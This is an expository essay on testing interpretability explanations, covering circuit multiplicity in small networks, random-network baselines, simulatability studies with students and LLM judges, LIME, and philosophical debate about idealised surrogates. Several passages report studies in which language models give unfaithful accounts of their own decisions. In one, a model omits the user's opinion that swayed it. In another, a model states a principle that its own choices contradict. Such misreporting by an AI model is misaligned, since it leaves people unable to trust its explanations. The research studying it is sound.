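Researchers can list every possible circuit in a small enough network, but not in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then ran every possible part of the network on its own, and 85 parts gave the right answer every time.

They next looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each part as logical steps. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one switch is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, or 45,543 in all.

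The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even after being overwritten with values from other inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. So this more demanding test, which used interventions, did not single out one explanation either.

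The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because they count a circuit again if it gains a neuron that makes no difference, and because a circuit can easily match a function of two switches. The number of explanations also fell when the same small network had to learn up to four functions at once, perhaps because it had fewer neurons to spare. Language models perform many tasks, but they are also far larger, and nobody knows which effect on the number of explanations is stronger. The experiment still shows that more than one circuit can reproduce a behaviour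 perfectly.

### A random network as the baseline

The simplest remedy is to apply the same method to random networks and see whether the trained one does better. *Dead Salmons* describes how to make this a proper statistical test. Researchers give copies of the network random weights, run the whole analysis on each copy, and count how many score at least as well as the trained network. If there are B copies and m of them do, then

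p = (1 + m) / (B + 1).

A small p means that the trained network's score would be unusual for a random one.

In an example with invented numbers, researchers train probes to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, using activations from two layers of a photograph classifier. Half the scenes are indoors, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The researchers repeat the analysis on 19 random copies.

| Invented results | Layer 2 | Layer 8 |
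|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 72% | 84% |
| Random copies, average | 70% | 66% |
| Random copies, highest | 75% | 71% |
| Copies that did at least as well as the trained network | 4 | 0 |
| p | 5/20 = 0.25 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

Layer 8 gains 18 percentage points over the random copies, and no copy came close. Layer 2 gains only 2 points, and four copies did as well or better, though both layers look impressive compared with guessing. But because the researchers tested two layers, a simple correction would require p to be 0.025 or less. With 19 copies, p cannot be below 0.05, so they need at least 39.

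*Dead Salmons* reports tests of this kind with 100 random networks. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did significantly better than those on random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

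What a randomisation test can show depends on which parts of the model are randomised. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a probe could read the location of places from a language model's activations for their names. *Dead Salmons* repeats the experiment on a small model and compares it with copies that keep the trained embeddings but have random later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers kept it higher, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The model's later layers seem to build up a representation of where places are, but much of the information was already in the embeddings. A comparison with completely random networks could not have separated the contribution of the later layers from that of the embeddings.

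### Controlling false discoveries

A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of entries, so a researcher who searches them for a connection with sentiment is likely to find some that match by chance, as in the salmon study. She can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the entries she selects, instead of trying to avoid every false alarm.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with "knockoffs". Each entry gets an artificial double that has the same correlations with the other entries but carries no extra information about sentiment. A simple classifier then chooses between them. An entry unrelated to sentiment should beat its double about as often as it loses to it, so the number of entries that lose by a wide margin is a good estimate of how many won by luck.

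Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active entries from one layer of a small Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and a target false discovery rate of 10%. The method selected 129 entries, which means that at most 11 lost by the same margin, since (1 + 11)/129 is just under 10%.

The paper goes too far in concluding that about a quarter of the entries carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. An entry may miss the threshold because its connection with sentiment is weak or because another entry carries the same information. The 10% is an average over many uses of the method, not a limit on the errors among these 129, and it depends on how well the doubles imitate the real entries. Most importantly, the test measures how entries relate to labels, not how the model uses those entries. Some entries from a random network would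 probably pass too, because they respond to words like "awful".

### New inputs and stated uncertainty

Interventions can show whether the model uses a piece of information, as they did in the network with two paths. But Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers may match an algorithm to a network's activations in any way, however complicated, they can generally find a match even in a random network. The matching procedure therefore has to be simple enough that the network, not the procedure, performs the computation.

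Another remedy is to test an explanation on inputs unlike those that suggested it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model uses the masculine "el doctor". Researchers find a neuron that controls this choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it may respond to men, in which case the model may not be biased at all. More sentences of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, but sentences about female doctors and male nurses can, because the explanations predict different results for them.

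Some uncertainty will usually remain, and *Dead Salmons* recommends stating it. Researchers should repeat the analysis with other data and settings and report how much the result varies. If several explanations fit equally well, they should present all of them, not just the one their program happened to find. For the network with two paths, researchers who haven't yet forced a neuron to a new value should report that either path would be enough.

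### What makes one explanation better than another

Scientists in other fields also face rival theories that fit the same data, and philosophers have long discussed how scientists choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on this work to list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They apply these virtues only to explanations that meet their four conditions for being mechanistic.

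Three virtues matter most to them. One is simplicity, which they admit has several competing definitions. Another is fruitfulness, or how well the explanation predicts data that nobody had when they thought of it. In symbols, accuracy is P(old data | E) and fruitfulness is P(new data | E), where E is the explanation. The third is that a good explanation is hard to vary. They define this as being at a local maximum of

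log P(old data | E) − k(E),

where k measures complexity. Any small change to such an explanation makes it fit worse or makes it more complicated without enough gain in fit.

One classifier mistook an empty glass for an astronaut. Someone who believes that it looks for spacesuits could add "except when there is an empty glass in front of the camera". The new account fits everything so far, but the exception covers only one case, and its inventor could add another exception after the next mistake. The claim that the classifier looks for round glass needs no exception. It also predicts that a goldfish bowl will fool the classifier, which can be tested.

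Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods neglect some of the virtues. Researchers can always make a sparse autoencoder's list longer, and some of its entries have little effect on what the model does, so its explanations may be easy to vary. Circuit explanations are more accurate, but researchers usually study circuits one at a time and seldom connect them or derive general laws.

They are more hopeful about "compact proofs", which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee that a model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. For the network that adds numbers modulo 113, anyone can prove the exact accuracy by running it on all 12,769 questions, without understanding how it works. A correct explanation should make it possible to prove nearly as high an accuracy with much less calculation. This method tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, but nobody yet knows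 how to obtain useful guarantees for much larger models.

The virtues are sensible guides, but they cannot replace evidence. We can't use them to choose between A and B in the network with two paths. The Clock was simple, accurate and easy to test, but later work overturned its account of the middle step.

Lee and colleagues set out a shorter list of standards. They argue that explanations must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to be of practical use to developers, who now judge models mainly by their test scores. An explanation of a model's mechanism could help developers repair a known fault, detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer or foresee a failure.

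Test scores can show that a shortcut is available to a model without showing whether the model relies on it. For example, some popular tests ask whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers discovered that models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, which suggested that the models had learned a shortcut. But in a different kind of study, Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger later found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use the shortcut.

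Lee and colleagues judge four families of methods by their three standards and find that none meets all three. They consider sparse autoencoders not reproducible, since different training data can yield different concepts, and they find that attention maps meet none of the standards. Their case for using explanations to evaluate models is therefore mostly about what better methods could do.

### Is it enough to beat a random network?

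*Dead Salmons* itself calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. Failing it casts serious doubt on an explanation, but many false explanations will pass. In the invented example, layer 8 passed easily, but this shows only that training made the information easier to read there, and the classifier might never use it. The Clock would also have passed, because a random network does not arrange numbers on a few circles.

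Someone who believes that each network has one true mechanism will want much more than this. *Dead Salmons* points out that no one can claim to have found such a mechanism unless the evidence can single it out, though the paper does not deny that one exists.

We may not need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that describe different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. People still consider mechanics explanatory. They can use an explanation that answers their questions, even if another would have worked equally well.

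This is reasonable as long as the questions are stated in advance, because an explanation can be good enough for some purposes and dangerous for others. If an engineer only wants to predict what the network with two paths will output, the circuit with A alone is enough. But if she deletes A to stop the behaviour, the behaviour will continue.

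## Predicting a model's answers as a test of understanding

An engineer who only wants to know what a network will output can judge an explanation by whether it improves her predictions. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well someone who has an explanation can predict the model's outputs. In the simplest test, the engineer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. This is too easy if the explanation contains the answer, as in "this patient has heart disease because of his chest pain." Researchers therefore often use a counterfactual test, in which she sees the model's answer for one patient, with or without the explanation, and then predicts its answer for a patient who differs in some respect, such as age.

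The person being tested has to predict what the model will say, even when the model is wrong. In the classroom game, the classifier labels an empty glass "astronaut". Someone who knows the classifier will predict this, but someone who only knows about glasses won't. Most inputs don't distinguish between these two people. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who answers every question correctly will predict 90% of its outputs without knowing anything about it. A high score therefore means little unless we know how well the same person would do without the explanation.

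Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement as a share of what was possible:

G = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, she has gained 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so G is 0.3. A G of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction right, and a negative G means that they made predictions less accurate.

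An average gain in the predictor's accuracy can hide explanations that mislead it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, call an explanation actively helpful if the predictor is right only with it, and actively harmful if the predictor is right only without it. If 10 explanations in 100 help and 8 harm, average accuracy rises by 2 percentage points.

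Early experiments with people were discouraging. In 2020, Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues showed people saliency maps for a photograph classifier and asked them to predict its output for new photographs. The maps helped people notice some of the features the classifier was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output. Romy Müller's 2024 review of 68 user studies found that saliency maps sometimes improved people's performance, but quite often made no difference or made it worse.

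### An experiment with students and language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which ought to be easier to use than a map. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each explained their answers in two ways, by reasoning step by step before answering and by justifying the answer afterwards.

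Hong and Roth then had the same three models write some follow-up questions freely. They made four other kinds by changing the original question in set ways, guided by the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. The first kind replaced a word, so that "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" became a question about a sports car. The second changed a quantity, so that "Do all birds fly?" became "Do some birds fly?" The third added context, such as that the pet somebody wants is a large wild tiger. The fourth changed an assumption, such as by asking what would follow if France had a president instead of a king.

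The human part of the study used 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered, each with seven follow-ups, one of each kind. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted the answers of a "robot", first without explanations and then with them. They were told to predict the robot's answer even if they thought it was wrong. They had to choose yes or no every time, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Follow-up question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
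|---|---|---|
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Two independent samples of that size would typically differ by about 2.6 percentage points by chance, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their study was too small to detect small effects well. When Hong and Roth changed an assumption, the students did worse than a coin toss with or without the explanation. Although the students were hardly more accurate overall, their average confidence rose considerably, from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of that rise may be due to practice, since the round with explanations came second.

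The students' written comments suggest why the gain was so uneven. Students did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up. They did badly when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and from this a student wrongly predicted that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

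Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have another language model make the predictions. They call it a judge. Hong and Roth used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a weaker judge and GPT-4.1 as a stronger one. Explanations raised the weaker judge's average score by 30 points when they took the form of step-by-step reasoning and by 32 when they were written afterwards. For the stronger judge, the gains were 15 and 16 points.

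These gains look far larger than the students' 2 points. But the judges, unlike the students, could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong prediction. Their appendix makes it possible to see how much that matters. The following figures are for the weaker judge, with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and follow-ups written by GPT-3.5:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
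|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the judge guessed | 44.2% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| Right predictions among all questions | 35.8% | 65.9% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. If the judge's accuracy when guessing had stayed at 80.8%, its score would still have risen to 62.4%, so about 27 of the 30 points came from guessing more often. The other conditions are similar. On average, the weaker judge guessed on 32% more of the questions when it had explanations, and the stronger judge on 15% more, but their accuracy when guessing rose by only about 3 and 2 points, which is close to the students' gain.

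This comparison slightly understates the value of the explanations, because a judge that attempts harder questions and is still usually right has benefited from them. If a coin toss settled every question the judge declined, the average gains would be about 15 points for the weaker judge and 8 for the stronger. So roughly half of the reported gain comes from how refusals are counted, and perhaps more, since a judge that had to guess would probably do better than a coin.

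The judges were also poor substitutes for people. On the questions that the students answered, the weaker judge's predictions matched the students' about 60% of the time and the stronger judge's about 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Judges that know the subject too well

A judge with knowledge of the subject can score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges to predict the labels that smaller classifiers gave to texts, such as the profession of the person in a short biography or the opinion in a film review. The classifier had labelled half of the test texts correctly and half wrongly, so a judge that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. When the judge received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of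 the classifier's output, it still scored above 0.7 on several sets of texts.

Let c be the share of the classifier's correct labels that the judge matches, and e the share of its errors. Each kind makes up half of the test, so

score = c/2 + e/2.

Since c cannot be more than 1, a score of 0.7 requires e/2 to be at least 0.2, so e is at least 0.4. The judge must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of them. Perhaps a text that misleads one model tends to mislead another. But the judge had no information about this classifier, so its score can't measure how well it understood the classifier.

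Adding explanations changed few predictions. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method linked "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another identified "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against that label. The judge's average score was 0.712 with either method. Poché and colleagues also tried telling the judge to reproduce another classifier's labels even when the judge disagreed with them, which generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most with labels that were hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance".

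An earlier design avoided the problem by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so the judge had to work out what each label meant from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this design with an "explanation" that merely names the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for any text the classifier assigns to Class 0. This contains no information about how the classifier reached its decision, but it scored higher than every genuine explanation method because it revealed what the labels meant.

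The judges in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger judges might make better use of explanations, though they would also know more about the subject. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's errors in the test and always comparing explanations with one that leaks the labels. Hase and Potts go further in one test, keeping only questions on which the judge and the model disagree about the correct answer, so a judge that relies on its own opinion will fail.

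### Which explanations help

Explanations of language models take several forms, and a judge may find some easier to use than others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes highlights, which mark parts of the input, from free-text explanations and from reasoning that the model writes before its answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares examples of all of these. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the judge, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The study used 1,204 such pairs of questions, and some of the questions had no answer in the passage.

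The table gives the percentage-point increase in predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, for the models with the smallest and largest gains.

| Explanation | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 | 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and a word from it | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Reasons given after the answer | 2.8 | 4.5 |
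| Influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Single words were almost useless, perhaps because of a limitation that Sun describes. A fact-checking model may connect the name "Rodney" in a claim with the same name in a piece of evidence, but a list of important words cannot show this connection. Whole sentences keep more of the connections. They also did much better than the smoother text that a language model wrote from the same kind of evidence, so readable prose does not guarantee a useful explanation.

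The success of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret, since in the January study it was slightly less useful than reasons given afterwards. The task may explain the difference, because a model reasoning about a passage writes down what it takes the passage to contain, which helps the judge predict its answers to other questions about the same passage. In one case, the judge was asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded and at first expected the model to give a date. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

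If this is right, one model's reasoning should also help a judge predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit seems to come from information about the passage, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

### Models explaining themselves

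The best evidence for self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases. The models had to decide, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or what a car should do when it cannot avoid hitting someone. In most tasks, the second case in each pair was a real one from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as judges.

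Explanations improved the judges' predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Measured by G, the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. They also varied by subject, averaging 0.43 for diabetes but only 0.06 for the moral dilemmas.

Even a perfect explanation could not always raise G to 1. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and that its explanations can vary too. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect by running two models repeatedly. A judge that always predicted the most likely answer would have reached a G of 0.78 for one model and 0.91 for the other, but with the explanations, G was about 0.35 for both. Most of the shortfall was therefore not due to randomness.

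A model's explanations could help a judge predict its answers without reporting what happened inside the model. A plausible explanation of heart disease, for example, might help simply because it lists the symptoms that matter. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The average G for each family of models was between 0.30 and 0.36 with the model's own explanations and between 0.28 and 0.33 with the substitutes. It was higher with the model's own explanations in all five families, by 0.017 to 0.043.

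They interpret this difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but the difference is small compared with what the substitutes could do. *From Plausible to Actionable* considers genuine introspection unlikely. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also found no sign of privileged knowledge in a different test. They trained two models on the same information about how one of them behaved, and the model learning about itself predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did.

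Self-explanations can also leave out the cause of an answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave models an account of a personal dispute and asked whether the writer was in the wrong, sometimes adding a sentence in which the user gave an opinion. They selected cases where this sentence had changed the answer and asked the model why it had given that answer. An 8-billion-parameter model mentioned the user's opinion in 1% of these cases, and a 397-billion-parameter model never did.

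Training can help with this kind of omission. Hase and Potts rewarded models for reasoning that let a judge predict their answers to changed questions. When the change removed a planted hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", training raised the judge's score by 35 points, but on more varied questions it raised the score by only 2 points.

### Can an unfaithful explanation give understanding?

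Hong and Roth accept that a model's self-explanations may be unfaithful, but hold that they can still help people understand its behaviour. They have a good case. If understanding is the ability to say what would happen in different circumstances, as Kuorikoski and Ylikoski maintain, then anyone who can predict more of a model's answers than before understands it better. Mayne and colleagues go further and measure an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps to predict the model's answers. This is too strong as a definition, but an explanation that kept leading to correct predictions across many different circumstances would have to reflect something the model responds to.

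The two accounts of modular addition show why the definition is too strong. Someone who believes the wrong account will still predict every answer. Only altering the network's parts would reveal her mistake, and a simulatability test normally changes just the inputs.

A false account can also fail on ordinary inputs. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which contradicts that principle.

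One possible explanation of the two choices is that the model always spares the women when the numbers are equal. If so, the stated principle would predict the model's choice correctly in every scene with men in the car's path and wrongly in every scene with women there. An observer who saw only scenes with men in the path would have a perfect score and no reason to doubt the principle, like the student who thinks the photograph classifier recognises spacesuits. Other explanations mislead observers too. For the ten models whose figures Mayne and colleagues list, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five judges to the wrong prediction.

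As with the model that translated "doctor" into Spanish, only a different kind of input can tell the rival explanations apart. Karvonen and colleagues use such inputs to study unexpected behaviour from real conversations. In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain a 50-line program containing the function "randomNum(max, min)". With 10 and 2 as inputs, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described a narrower range that stopped at 9.

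One might suppose that the long program had confused the model. That would fit the original mistake, and it would correctly predict mistakes in other long programs of this sort. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent edit the user's message and sample new responses each time:

| Change to the user's message | Wrong descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |
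| Add a comment explaining what the two inputs do | 73% |
| Rename the inputs "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |

The names mattered because "max" and "min" suggest the ends of a range, and the mistake became rarer as the names became less suggestive. The length of the program evidently made no difference. Someone who knows this can predict what Gemma will do with names nobody has tried, without knowing what happens inside the model when it processes them. Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations concern the model's behaviour, not its internal computation.

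They used thousands of such experiments to test other kinds of explanation. A judge read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit would greatly change the model's behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the judge's estimates. The tools usually detected both the feature that mattered and the behaviour it led to, but they hardly ever connected the two. One tool's output included the connection in only 0.6% of cases where the edit had an effect. The judge could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment, so this result is not evidence against ablation or the study of circuits.

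Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results. Some learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their own behaviour. They became about as good at this as a much stronger outside model, including on conversations from a source they had not trained on. Others learned to write out the causes of their behaviour. Their explanations helped weak judges but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong.

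## When a simplified explanation still informs

Scientists often explain things with accounts they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to the amount of gas n, its temperature T and a constant R. It explains why a balloon swells as it rises and the pressure around it falls. If the pressure halves and the temperature stays the same, the volume doubles. But the law assumes that molecules take up no space and never attract one another. Real molecules do both. Philosophers call a deliberate distortion like this an idealisation. The frictionless plane in school physics is another example.

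The van der Waals equation adds terms to the ideal gas law for the molecules' size and attraction. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the two equations agree to within half a percent. In a quarter-litre flask, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 99 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 61. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law stops working. They also learn from its success at low pressure that attraction between molecules hardly matters there.

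Other idealisations do harm. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computing, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km but let nitrogen from farms spread much farther. The institute later removed this simplification because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The simplification was harmful because it distorted something people were using the model to find out. Falsehood alone can't explain the harm, since both models contain falsehoods.

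### How LIME builds a local surrogate

LIME, the method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, distorts its target too. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, LIME deletes random words. For a photograph, it greys out random patches.
2. Run the opaque model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
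4. Fit a linear formula g, with a limited number of features, that makes the weighted error as small as possible. The error is the sum of weight × (model's output − g's output)² over all the copies.

Suppose an opaque model predicts the crop from a bed of tomatoes, in kilograms, from w litres of water a day and h hours of sun. Its formula, which LIME has no access to, is 6w − w² + h. A gardener asks why it predicts 10 kg for a bed with 1 litre and 5 hours. To keep the arithmetic short, LIME makes only four altered copies here, and σ is such that a copy one unit away counts half as much as the original. (A copy two units away would count one-sixteenth as much.)

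| Water | Sun | Model's prediction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | ½ |
| 2 | 5 | 13 | ½ |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | ½ |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | ½ |

Going from 0 to 2 litres of water adds 8 kg, or 4 kg a litre. Two more hours of sun add 2 kg, or 1 kg an hour. The best-fitting formula is 0.67 + 4w + h, from which the gardener learns that a litre of water adds four times as much as an hour of sun. The next table compares this surrogate with the model for other beds.

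| Water | Sun | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 11.75 | 11.67 |
| 1 | 8 | 13 | 12.67 |
| 3 | 5 | 14 | 17.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 25.67 |

The surrogate is accurate near the original bed but badly wrong at 5 litres. Above 3 litres, the model predicts a smaller crop for every extra litre, while the surrogate keeps adding 4 kg per litre. The surrogate captures the effect of sun well everywhere because the model is also linear in sun. If LIME explained the prediction for a bed with 5 litres, it would find that each extra litre reduces the predicted crop by 4 kg, which would be accurate near that bed.

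*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's explanations are uncertain in practice because it draws altered copies of the input at random. Some behaviour also has no good explanation in the permitted form. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the sepia colour covers the whole image.

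The formula also describes only the model, not how tomatoes grow. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not show how the world produces the outcome. A gardener who wants to know whether too much water really harms tomatoes needs an experiment or some knowledge of botany.

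Local surrogates can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look may explain some of the change, but probably not most of it. A very rough explanation was enough to find this fault because the students needed to know only which part of the picture mattered.

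### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that people should not rely on such explanations when a decision can seriously harm someone. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of an opaque model is a second model that imitates most of the first one's behaviour.
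2. If the second model matched everything the first one computes, it would be the first model.
3. In that case people could read the original, and they would not need a separate explanation.
4. People do need one, so the second model fails to match the first somewhere.
5. Nobody can be certain where it fails. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know which cases these are.
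6. So people cannot trust the explanation, and cannot trust the original model because of it.

Premise 2 is true only if "matched" means that the two models compute their answers the same way. A surrogate can give the same outputs but compute them differently, and Rudin considers this the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and similar facts, which are correlated with race in the data. The linear model could then predict the scores well but still be wrong about how COMPAS computes them. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

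Premise 1 covers only surrogates that imitate a whole model, so the argument doesn't apply to the many explanations that don't. For example, the account of how a small language model closes quotation marks omits nearly everything else in the network, but the omission doesn't make it wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "surrogate" more broadly, for any simpler description built to answer chosen questions about a system. Such a surrogate only has to be right about those questions.

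Premise 5 matters most in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a complete match is often impossible, but LIME can at least report how well its formula fits the copies it made. If the gardener knew that the tomato formula was reliable below 2 litres, its mistakes at 5 litres would do her no harm. Engineers trust the ideal gas law, even though it is wrong in many cases, because they know which cases those are.

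Rudin's advice to use readable models doesn't depend on this argument. She reports that a readable model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. When a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, a court has little reason to use the opaque model and then explain it.

### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogate models work differently from the models they explain and sometimes give different outputs. He argues that they can still provide a significant degree of understanding. If these differences prevented that, he says, the ideal gas law couldn't provide it either.

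He names three benefits of idealisation and finds all of them in LIME. One is that an idealised model is simple enough for people to follow. Another is that it can mark factors that make no difference by setting them to an obviously false value, such as zero. LIME does this when it greys out the parts of a photograph that hardly affected the label.

Third, an idealised model can isolate one pattern among many. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that have not, and biologists use a model of repeated exchanges between two bats to explain how this habit could evolve. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect evolution, but leaving them out lets biologists see the effect of returned favours more clearly. Similarly, LIME ignores large changes to an input so that people can see what small ones would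 do. Small changes are more relevant to a loan applicant, who may be able to earn slightly more but is unlikely to triple her income.

Fleisher's reply refutes the claim that a false model can never give understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular LIME explanation gives it. The comparison with the gas law is weakest on flagging. Physicists set the attraction between molecules to zero because they have reason to think it negligible. Someone looking at a LIME picture can't tell whether a patch is grey because it didn't matter or because the user asked for only the ten most important patches and it came eleventh.

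He admits that successful uses of these methods may be rare at present, since different methods often disagree about which features mattered. He would judge them as scientists judge other models, by how well they fit the evidence and predict new cases. The standard is reasonable, but each explanation still has to be checked.

### Páez on toy models

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez compares the small decision trees he favours as surrogates to toy models in science, but he doubts that the trees are idealisations of any familiar kind.

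Scientists use Galilean idealisations to make calculations manageable, and hope to remove them when they have better mathematics or faster computers. A surrogate model's distortions are meant to stay, because without them it would turn back into the original model, which people couldn't understand. Aristotelian idealisations keep the real causes of a phenomenon and leave out the rest. Páez says that surrogates can't be Aristotelian idealisations either, because several equally accurate surrogates may use different features, and there is no known truth to judge them against.

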